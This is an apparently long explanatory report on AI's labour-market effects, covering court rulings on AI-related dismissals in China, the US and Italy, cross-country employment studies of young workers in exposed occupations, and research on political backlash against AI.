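In many European firms, management has to consult elected employee representatives, such as a works council, on certain decisions. In Austria, a works council reviews every dismissal. The research that Traverso and colleagues review mostly links worker representation with more automation. In a European survey of companies, Belloc and co-authors found that firms with employee representation were more likely to use automation technologies. Acemoglu and Restrepo found more robots where more workers belonged to unions.

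Unions may welcome machines that make work safer or less exhausting, but they have good reason to object to machines that mainly replace people. Belloc and co-authors think that workers' representatives favour technology that complements workers' skills, and press for jobs to be redesigned to suit it. Employers also have more reason to automate when unionised workers are well paid, so a high number of robots doesn't prove that unions wanted them.

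These studies cover robots and older kinds of automation. Unions commonly support such technology because it spares workers heavy lifting, but that reason doesn't apply to an AI model that drafts letters for a clerk. Representatives can still influence how the saved time is used, for instance by consenting in exchange for retraining or a promise of no dismissals. Such an agreement could raise adoption and lower the share of freed labour that the employer cuts.

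### Three rulings in China

In three prominent cases in 2025 and 2026, Chinese arbitrators and courts ruled that an employer may not dismiss someone because AI can do the job.

A technology company in Hangzhou hired a man surnamed Zhou in November 2022 to check the output of AI models, at 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When language models took over this work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, Zhou sought more through arbitration and won. The company went to court and lost, then lost its appeal.

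The Beijing case concerned a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. In 2024 his employer automated the collection with AI, abolished his department and dismissed him. He demanded compensation for unlawful dismissal, which is double the statutory severance pay. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that arbitrators and two courts ruled in his favour.

A technology company in Guangzhou replaced a graphic designer surnamed Wei with AI after more than three years and paid him 41,000 yuan. The city's intermediate court upheld a ruling that the company owed him another 35,000 yuan, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*.

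#### The test of "objective circumstances"

All three employers made the same kind of argument. Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Official guidance in Beijing limits this to changes nobody could have foreseen when they signed the contract. The Hangzhou court gave relocations and mergers as typical examples.

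The judges and arbitrators reasoned that a company chooses to adopt AI to stay competitive, so the change is a business decision, not an outside event, and the company has to bear the risk. The employers in Hangzhou and Beijing also failed to show that they had properly tried to agree new terms with their workers. The Hangzhou court considered a 40% pay cut unreasonable, and the Beijing employer couldn't show that it had properly consulted the worker about changing his contract.

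These rulings don't ban dismissing workers because of AI. Taylor Wessing points out that Article 36 still allows an employer and a worker to end the contract by mutual agreement. Article 41 permits collective redundancies after a restructuring or a "major technological innovation". A company might therefore find it easier to justify laying off a whole department than one supervisor.

The rulings mainly make an individual dismissal more expensive. Wei's total came to 76,000 yuan, not quite double what the company had first paid. The Hangzhou company originally offered Zhou about twelve and a half months' salary. If AI did all his work at little cost, the company could recover even twice that sum in 25 months.

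Many displaced workers will never get such a ruling. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state has neither the capacity nor much interest in enforcing its labour laws rigorously. At 35, Zhou is also too old for many Chinese technology companies, so winning the case may not have got him back into comparable work. One of Taylor Wessing's lawyers argues that China's legal protection can be stronger than in much of Europe, but it may do little for workers who can't afford to bring a case.

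### The same dismissal in America and Italy

If Zhou had worked in California, proving that AI had replaced him would not have helped. Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, without giving a reason, as long as they don't do so on forbidden grounds such as race or disability. Workers challenging an AI-related dismissal therefore need a different argument.

In 2026, Meta employees claimed that the company had used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026) reports that Judge William Orrick declined to block the 26 disputed dismissals. He said the employees "were not in the rooms" where managers made the decisions. American workers in this position have to show how their employer selected them, which usually only the employer knows.

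Italian law requires employers to have a reason for dismissing a worker, but the reason can be economic. A cybersecurity company in Rome employed a graphic designer from March 2022 to May 2023, then abolished her post. The Rome court rejected her claim that the dismissal was unlawful (Tribunale di Roma, 2025). Bellini and Nigro (2026) explain in *Ammesso l’impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale* that the judge found the reorganisation genuine, including the use of AI for some of her former tasks.

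The Italian press called a designer's dismissal the first caused by AI, but this exaggerates AI's role. The company was in financial trouble and wanted to focus on its main business. According to Giustizia Insieme, an Italian law journal, colleagues took over the design work and AI helped with what was left. Pillera notes in *Licenziamento con IA* that the company also proved it had no other suitable job for her.

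The designers in Rome and Guangzhou lost their jobs in similar ways, but only the one in Guangzhou won. Italian law allows dismissal for reasons connected with production and the organisation of work, which can include the employer's own decisions, while the Chinese provision requires a change from outside the company. The financial crisis also strengthened the Italian company's case, so the Italian ruling doesn't settle whether a profitable firm could dismiss a designer simply because AI is cheaper.

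### Workers beyond the reach of the law

About two billion people, more than 60% of the world's workers, work informally, according to ILO figures cited by TUAC. Most of them have no employer, so dismissal law doesn't apply to them. Others have an employer but no enforceable contract. A shop owner can dismiss an unregistered bookkeeper without notice and at no cost, even if the country's labour code is as strict as France's. Her job belongs in the 8-month row of the payback example.

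Strict dismissal laws might encourage firms to hire informally. Partly for this reason, the OECD has recommended simpler or cheaper rules for formal employment in countries such as Indonesia and Costa Rica. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, replies that lower costs for employers can't help people who have no employer. It says there is more evidence for better enforcement, such as frequent inspections, which have made formal jobs more attractive. If the unions are right, weakening dismissal law would expose formal clerks to faster automation without bringing many informal clerks under its protection.

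In the *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg and colleagues found that countries with more informal work have a smaller share of tasks exposed to automation, but technology would purely replace labour in a larger share of those exposed tasks. This suggests that workers with the least legal protection face the more harmful kind of automation, although the pattern reverses among countries with similar income per person.

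Four invented countries show how this can happen.

| | Informal workers | Exposed tasks in which technology only replaces labour |
|---|---|---|
| Poor country A | 90% | 46% |
| Poor country B | 80% | 50% |
| Rich country C | 30% | 26% |
| Rich country D | 20% | 30% |

Across all four countries, those with more informal work tend to have higher replacement shares, because both are high in poor countries. But A has more informal work than B and a lower replacement share, and the same is true of C compared with D.

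Garg and colleagues' data from 92 countries suggest that the large replacement share in informal economies comes from something related to low income, such as reliance on simple rule-based software, and not from informality itself. At a given income, informal economies may have more work that depends on personal trust and local knowledge, which the team found to be an obstacle to automation. This is a guess, since the *Atlas* doesn't record informal workers' daily tasks.

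## Effects on employment so far, country by country

Researchers can now compare predictions about AI and jobs with payroll records, tax registers and online CVs covering the period since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. None of the studies below finds that AI has caused a large fall in total employment. Their results differ for young people starting office careers, whose employment has weakened in American payroll data but not in Finnish tax records.

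### A 19% gap among young Americans

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

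Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap between them is:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed occupations. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

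News reports often quote an older figure of 13%, which became 16% in a later version of the study. Both came from a regression that removes shocks affecting a whole firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Since 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as for those in the least exposed. An accounts department that once hired two school-leavers a year might now hire one, without dismissing anyone.

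Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mainly use AI to automate tasks from those in which it mainly assists them. For each standard deviation increase in automation, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points lower at ages 26 to 30, and barely lower after 40. Use of AI as an assistant had no clear link with employment among the young and a small positive one among workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because there is no obvious reason why a general downturn would affect occupations differently depending on how people use AI in them.

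Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations also fell most steeply, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. But these states probably have more technology companies, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

Evidence on pay is mixed. In the ADP data, base salaries grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, and young recruits' starting pay had no obvious link with exposure. Research reported by IESE, a Spanish business school, found that starting wages fell 10.8% in highly exposed American sectors and advertised wages fell 8.7%, with the largest losses in junior positions. Official wage statistics showed a smaller fall of 4.9%. ADP's payroll records directly measure what firms pay, but they leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, and cover only ADP's clients.

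### Other American data

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points less in the survey, where the difference could be due to chance.

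The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey account for part of this. The 19% figure may therefore be fairly accurate for office industries but overstate the gap in the country as a whole.

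*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. It compares how young workers' employment changed in exposed jobs and in other jobs, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed jobs saw a relative fall of roughly an eighth, although the actual number employed hardly changed. Older workers' employment in exposed jobs may have risen relative to other jobs, but that estimate is imprecise.

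The newest test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), uses the same survey for June, July and August 2026, months when many graduates enter the labour market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

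These results can be compatible with the ADP data. A graduate who can't find work as a junior accountant and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and the ADP data show young people's employment growing in less exposed occupations. Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI Tsunami hitting jobs* (2026) fit this account. Unemployment among recent graduates stayed at about 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share in jobs that don't usually require a degree edged up to 42%. So far, the harm to young Americans seems to be worse jobs more than unemployment.

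### Rival explanations

#### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was 17.9 percentage points lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates changed this gap only to 17.8 points. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring, but the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI.

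The measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) concludes that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring is particularly weak.

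The end of the pandemic hiring boom is harder to dismiss. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. That relative level has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if firms were only correcting for too much hiring, the decline should have stopped once employment returned to its old level. That is a good argument, but the speed of the decline is evidence against their conclusion. The exposed occupations lost about 5 points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022, and have declined at about the same rate since. If AI took over as the cause, the decline did not visibly speed up when it did. The results are similar when technology firms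 or computer occupations are excluded, so a slump confined to that industry can't explain them.

#### Remote work, offshoring and education

Employers may have cut some junior office jobs because of remote work rather than AI, since jobs that people can do from home are easier to move abroad and new recruits may learn less when their colleagues are not in the office. But young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations that are hard to do remotely, such as bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks. Controlling for remote work reduces the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

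Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that research using online CVs and job advertisements gives remote work a much larger role, but they could not reproduce that result with payroll data. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking remote work to unemployment in 2026. Remote work and offshoring could therefore explain part of the decline, though probably not all of it.

Controlling for education reduces the gap the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

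Recent graduates may be less well prepared because schools closed during the pandemic, in which case the lower figure is the better one. But AI is good at applying the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If that is why graduates' jobs suffer, the control removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The data can't show which explanation is correct.

#### A slow labour market, and cuts blamed on AI

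American firms now hire and dismiss fewer people than they did in 2022. This is hardest on people who don't yet have a job, and many exposed occupations recruit straight from university, so slow hiring could help explain the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. However, the gap also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree. In both groups, newcomers depend on hiring about equally in exposed and unexposed occupations.

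Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because automation sounds better to investors than weak sales. This would distort any count of layoffs attributed to AI. It can't distort payroll studies, which don't use employers' explanations, but those studies show only which workers are missing from the workforce, not why firms didn't hire them.

### Denmark: fewer young workers, but not because of chatbots

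Researchers can get closer to the cause in Denmark because they can see which workplaces use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers.

The researchers compared workplaces that encourage the use of chatbots with workplaces that don't, before and after November 2022. Total hours followed the same path in both groups, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2%. Hiring, departures and the share of young staff did not diverge either. Using chatbots did not change workers' earnings, and nearly 98% of users agreed that AI had not affected what they earned.

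Early-career employment has nevertheless fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the share of early-career workers in the occupations studied fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8%. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.33 points at these workplaces as a result. At most, chatbots therefore account for:

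0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the decline.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, an American study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, makes a similar comparison but reaches a different result. It uses CVs of 62 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. According to a summary by Finnish economists, junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell by 9% to 10% relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired less. A fall of that size would lower the Danish share of early-career workers by about 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish data.

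The two studies define adoption differently: a Danish workplace counts if it encourages people to use a chatbot, while an American firm counts if it advertises for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Building AI into operations is much closer to the reorganisation that can make junior staff unnecessary. It is also rarer, and firms that are already restructuring may be more likely to advertise for it. The Danish comparison better isolates the effect of chatbots, but it provides little evidence about more ambitious uses of AI.

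#### Why firms' total employment can hide the change

Studies of whole firms can easily miss a fall in the hiring of young people. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people, 80 of them aged 22 to 25, and recruits 150 in a normal year to replace those who leave. If it recruits 10% fewer and all the missing recruits are young, it ends the year with 15 fewer employees:

15 ÷ 1,000 = 1.5% of all staff

15 ÷ 80 = 19% of young staff

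A researcher who looked only at total employment might miss a fall in the number of young workers. If AI also made a firm more productive and it hired a few experienced people, total employment could even rise. Humlum and Vestergaard avoid this problem by measuring young workers separately, but many studies of firms don't have workers' ages.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also miss effects that both share. If every manager in Copenhagen stops hiring trainees because they expect AI to do the work in two years, young people lose openings equally at both kinds of firm. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the Danish decline, along with the state of the economy.

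The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents became common in offices. By then, some chatbot users had taken on new tasks, and most said they spent the time they saved on other work. Employers may not yet have used the time savings to reduce their payrolls.

### Finland, Britain and Germany

*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) is the closest match to the American payroll study. It repeats that study with the same exposure ratings and statistical model, using tax records that cover nearly all private-sector employees in Finland, about 1.29 million a month, up to September 2025.

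Employment of Finns aged 26 to 30 fell slightly, but by about as much in occupations with low exposure to AI as in those with high exposure. Employment of those aged 22 to 25 rose and fell with the seasons, with no lasting gap between high- and low-exposure occupations. After controls for shocks to each firm, young people's employment had, if anything, risen in the more exposed occupations. There were no lasting differences in pay either.

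Kauhanen and Rouvinen also look at people up to 30, because Finns enter university later than Americans and many are still students at 22. They present the results mostly as graphs without a headline estimate, so it is hard to judge how large an effect they could have missed. But their data cover almost all of Finland's private sector, while ADP's cover only some employers.

British results fall between the American and Finnish ones. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a study by Klein Teeselink in which firms one standard deviation more exposed to AI than others cut junior positions by 0.4% and hardly changed senior ones. As in the United States, firms made these cuts by hiring less. In Germany, Storm and co-authors found no meaningful job losses on average, though workers without deep expertise faced a higher risk of displacement.

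Young people may also avoid exposed occupations by choice. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe research by Goller and co-authors, which found that after ChatGPT's launch, Swiss teenagers searched less for apprenticeships that require strong language and reasoning skills. The number of apprenticeship contracts did not fall at first, but the quality of applicants for exposed jobs such as commercial employee fell. If the same happened elsewhere, fewer good applicants, rather than fewer openings, would explain part of any fall in young clerks' employment.

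### One method for both sides of the Atlantic

These national results are hard to compare because they use different data and definitions. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies one method to online CVs from large firms in the United States and the EU, up to October 2025. It compares employment in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and month, so a bad year for the whole firm doesn't affect the result.

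Employment trends in the United States and the EU are similar. After October 2022, entry-level employment fell by 8.6% in the United States and 8.1% in the EU. With controls for shocks to each firm, entry-level employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 3.1% relative to the least exposed fifth in the United States, and by 3.2% in the EU. In junior positions, one level above entry level, the relative declines were 5.3% and 4.0%.

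Several features of the study make this similarity less impressive. Multinationals with enough staff in both regions appear in both samples, and a company that freezes recruitment worldwide will produce the same pattern in both. The samples also leave out small firms, which employ many Europeans, and people don't always keep their CVs up to date.

The choice of exposure scores is a bigger problem. Bagnoli and colleagues tested three sets on 30 large American companies and chose the one whose ranking best matched the falls in junior employment. That set is based partly on the tone of news coverage. The gap between the most and least exposed groups at these companies was about 4 percentage points on Eloundou and colleagues' scores, but more than 10 on the chosen scores. Because the chosen scores were picked to fit the job losses, they can't provide independent evidence that exposure predicts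 those losses. This problem affects the comparison between regions less, since that comparison uses the same scores for both.

### Asia and the debate in Bangkok

IMF researchers found that employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10% in the Asia-Pacific region, while demand for people who can use AI has grown. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, reported this finding in October 2026. But she also wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far.

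The two statements are consistent. In the example of the firm with 1,000 employees, recruiting 10% fewer people reduced total employment by only 1.5% in a year. But the 10% figure doesn't show how much AI contributed, since employers may have wanted fewer office workers for other reasons. It also combines countries as different as Japan and India.

Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, was less cautious at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok that month. He said that demand for graduates' first jobs was falling and that "the evidence is already very clear", especially in the most exposed sectors, *Human Resources Director* reports. Also at the meetings, Georgieva called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" that was reducing demand for routine work and adding lower-paid jobs in sectors such as construction.

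Tharman was talking about new graduates and Georgieva's article was about the whole labour market, so they disagree less than it seems. Tharman's claim fits the American payroll data and the fall in Asian demand, but it is too strong as a general statement. The evidence from Finland contradicts it, and in Denmark young people's employment fell without any sign that chatbot use was the cause.

In the same report, the IMF also compared regions within countries. After five years, employment in occupations vulnerable to AI was 3.6% lower in regions where employers strongly demanded AI skills than in regions with weaker demand. The two groups of regions differ in many other ways. The result may also partly reflect older technology, because five years is longer than generative AI has been in wide use.

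### How well exposure has predicted job losses

The table compares the main results for young or junior workers.

| Study | Where | Data up to | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations at ADP clients | 19% gap |
| *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* | United States | 2025 | Firms that adopt generative AI and others | 9% to 10% fall |
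| Bagnoli and colleagues | United States and EU | October 2025 | Most and least exposed occupations in large firms | Junior positions: 5.3% fall in US, 4.0% in EU |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | December 2024 | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | No difference |
| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Finland | September 2025 | More and less exposed occupations, private sector | No lasting gap |

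In the United States, exposure scores have predicted fairly well which occupations saw employment weaken among young people. They have worked poorly for experienced workers, whose employment in the same occupations kept growing, and they did not predict employment changes in Finland. Even in the United States, how much AI automated the work was a better predictor than exposure alone.

Rankings of countries by exposure have been tested less rigorously. The United States, Denmark and Finland rank close together because all three are rich and have many office workers, so the rankings can't explain why their results differ. Demand for exposed workers has fallen in the Asia-Pacific region, and the World Bank found fewer job postings in India and China, where national exposure is lower than in Finland. So far, national exposure has not reliably predicted where hiring weakens first, although the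 Asian evidence covers demand and postings, not employment.

Labour law does not convincingly explain the difference between the United States and Europe. Hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, yet Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut jobs. American firms adjusted by hiring fewer people, which Finnish firms can also do. If anything, strict dismissal rules should lead firms to make more of the adjustment by hiring fewer young people. Labour law could still matter indirectly by discouraging firms from reorganising around AI.

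Adoption rates don't explain the difference in employment effects either. Kauhanen and Rouvinen report that 37% of employed Finns used generative AI at work in 2025, while one American survey found 46% in mid-2025 and 36% in December. How deeply firms use AI may matter more. American firms that hired people to integrate AI cut junior jobs, while Danish firms that only encouraged employees to use chatbots did not. However, no study has measured integration the same way in both countries.

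Differences in method probably account for much of the contrast. The United States and the EU look almost the same when measured with a single method. Within the United States, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was six times as large in ADP's records as in the household survey. The main evidence against method explaining everything comes from Finland, where Kauhanen and Rouvinen copied the American method and still found no gap.

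Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, since the American data run nine months longer than the Finnish data and 18 months longer than the Danish. If a gap opens in the Nordic registers once they include 2026, the difference was mostly a delay in Europe. Otherwise, the American decline probably has more to do with ADP's clients, or with American conditions, than with what AI can do.

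## Political backlash against AI, country by country

Job losses evidently don't fully explain political anger about AI. Few people seem to have lost their jobs to AI so far, and the clearest losses are among young Americans whom firms never hired. Yet in November 2026, voters in ten American states rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. In much of Asia, people are more excited than nervous about AI, even though employers there want fewer workers in exposed occupations.

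Several things have to happen before economic change causes a political reaction. People have to lose something, or expect to. They have to blame technology rather than a bad manager, foreign competition or immigrants. They also need a way to act, such as a union or a vote. Even then, the government may calm them with unemployment benefits or retraining, or a mainstream party may take up their cause before a radical one does.

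Whether people will blame AI is especially hard to predict. A clerk who loses her job a month after her employer installs an AI system has a good idea why, but a school-leaver who applies for ten clerical jobs and gets none may never learn that AI played a part.

### Robots and the radical right

The best evidence that automation changes votes comes from research on industrial robots. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

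A voter's current job is a poor guide to what robots have done to him. A man who lost a factory job and now drives a van would look safe. Anelli and his co-authors therefore estimated which jobs a person with his education and background would probably have held in his region before robots spread. In outline, their measure is:

vulnerability = Σ (chance of holding a job × how easily machines can do it) × pace of robot adoption

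Suppose the van driver would once have had a 60% chance of being a machine operator, a job with an automation score of 0.8, and a 40% chance of being a driver, with a score of 0.3. Weighting each score by its probability and adding the results gives 0.6. His vulnerability is 0.6 times the number of robots his country adds per 1,000 workers, so it is 1.2 if the country adds two and 0.3 if it adds half a robot.

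Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, reports that people more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after controlling for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. They were also more likely to support the radical left, though this effect was significantly weaker. They were less likely to have permanent contracts and less satisfied with democracy.

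A country's politics might influence how many robots its firms buy, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. In an earlier version of the study, Anelli and his co-authors dealt with this by predicting each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries, and the result held.

Stanig suspects the anger turned to the right partly because unions had declined, though he and his colleagues had not yet tested this when he spoke to Dolan. Colantone sees one advantage of automation over import competition, which wiped out whole industrial districts. Firms that install robots tend to be successful, he told Bocconi University, so in principle they make money that governments could redistribute.

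Carl Frey, who co-wrote the 47% estimate, found a similar pattern in the United States. In *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), support for Donald Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in local labour markets with more exposure to robots, after allowing for trade and offshoring. They estimate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election.

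Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so a shift too small to matter in most elections would have been enough to change the result. The calculation changes only the number of robots, but without them, some of the same factories might have moved abroad, and the candidates might have campaigned differently.

### Why office workers may vote differently

Robots mainly replaced manual workers in industrial regions. The office workers exposed to generative AI are more likely to have degrees and live in cities, and in some countries they are younger, so they start with different political loyalties. Many also expect to gain from AI.

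*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) scores American counties by how much people in their residents' occupations use Claude, counting automation twice as heavily as assistance. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024. Muro and his colleagues attribute this to where office workers live, not to any effect of AI on votes. Robots may have tipped the 2016 election in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but these states are only moderately exposed to AI, so they are not the obvious places for it to have the same effect. Arizona and Georgia, two other swing states, are among the 15 most exposed states.

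So far, AI may have helped the American left. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, measured how much vacancies for AI jobs tightened each county's labour market between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. A one-standard-deviation increase in this tightening raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points overall, with a rise of about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

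Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons why growth in AI jobs helped Democrats. Moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a better local economy, and the new jobs attracted educated people who already leaned left. The first reason favored Democrats because they held the presidency, so the same boom might help Republicans under a Republican president. The study measures hiring for AI jobs, so it can't show how voters react when AI takes jobs away.

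Two studies of Europe reach opposite conclusions about whether workers exposed to AI are more likely to support the populist or radical right. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that western Europeans in occupations exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. He argues that they expect AI to raise their pay more than it threatens their jobs. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?* covers 26 European countries and links exposure to more support for the radical right. It suggests that exposed workers trust politicians less and wrongly blame migrants.

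The two studies cover different countries, and the second bases its exposure scores on patents. Its survey data come from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so they don't show how office workers have responded to chatbots. Lall's explanation depends on workers' optimism, so it could quickly stop applying if their employers began to cut jobs.

### Fear of AI and trust in democracy

In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Granulo, Raff and Fuchs analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, people tended to think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy.

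Dissatisfied people might simply be gloomier about everything, so *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), from LMU, a university in Munich, also included experiments in Britain and the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces workers, and others read about one in which it creates jobs. The first group then expressed less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to take part in decisions about AI. Fear of job loss can thus damage trust before any jobs are lost, but it may also make people withdraw from politics instead of protesting.

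*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Others read an invented politician's statement about AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

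Battiston and colleagues also invited all participants to sign a real petition. About 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did, and most of the signatures went to the balanced petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points, and the researchers conclude that, overall, making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation. If politicians can shift opinions on AI but can't get people to act on them, they have little reason to campaign on it.

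*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while warnings about human extinction had the least. This is more encouraging for activists, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Battiston and colleagues. A message about jobs can work better than other messages about AI and still persuade few people to act.

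Using AI affects people differently from reading about it. In an experiment with 1,041 participants, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) had British adults use generative AI. Using it made them like the technology more and did not make them feel that their own jobs were at greater risk. They still became more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps because they were worried about other people.

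#### What benefits can't replace

If people object only to losing income, a government can compensate them. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India to find out what else they would miss. Only 26% of workers valued their jobs mainly for the money. The others cared most about a sense of purpose, the company of colleagues or status. A fifth would keep working even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

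The workers who cared most about money were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and had the strongest desire to tear down existing institutions. But when people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply among those who valued work for other reasons. This could help explain why generous welfare states did not stop the radical right from gaining votes among workers threatened by robots. The survey can't show whether fear of AI caused the distrust. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

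### Who worries about AI?

The polling firm Ipsos asks people in 32 countries whether AI products make them excited or nervous. In 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were generally more excited, and those in Europe and North America more nervous, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). Worldwide, the two feelings were almost equally common, often in the same people, so being nervous about AI doesn't necessarily mean opposing it. Adults under 35 were the most likely to be nervous (52%) and the most likely to be excited (56%), Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports.

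Exposure explains part of the regional pattern, since Europe and North America have more office work. Granulo and his co-authors also found that the belief that AI destroys jobs was most common in richer European countries. But Britain and Japan both have large office workforces, so exposure can't explain why their attitudes differ. In Britain, 62% of people are nervous about AI and 29% are excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. In Japan, 31% are nervous and 47% are excited, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026).

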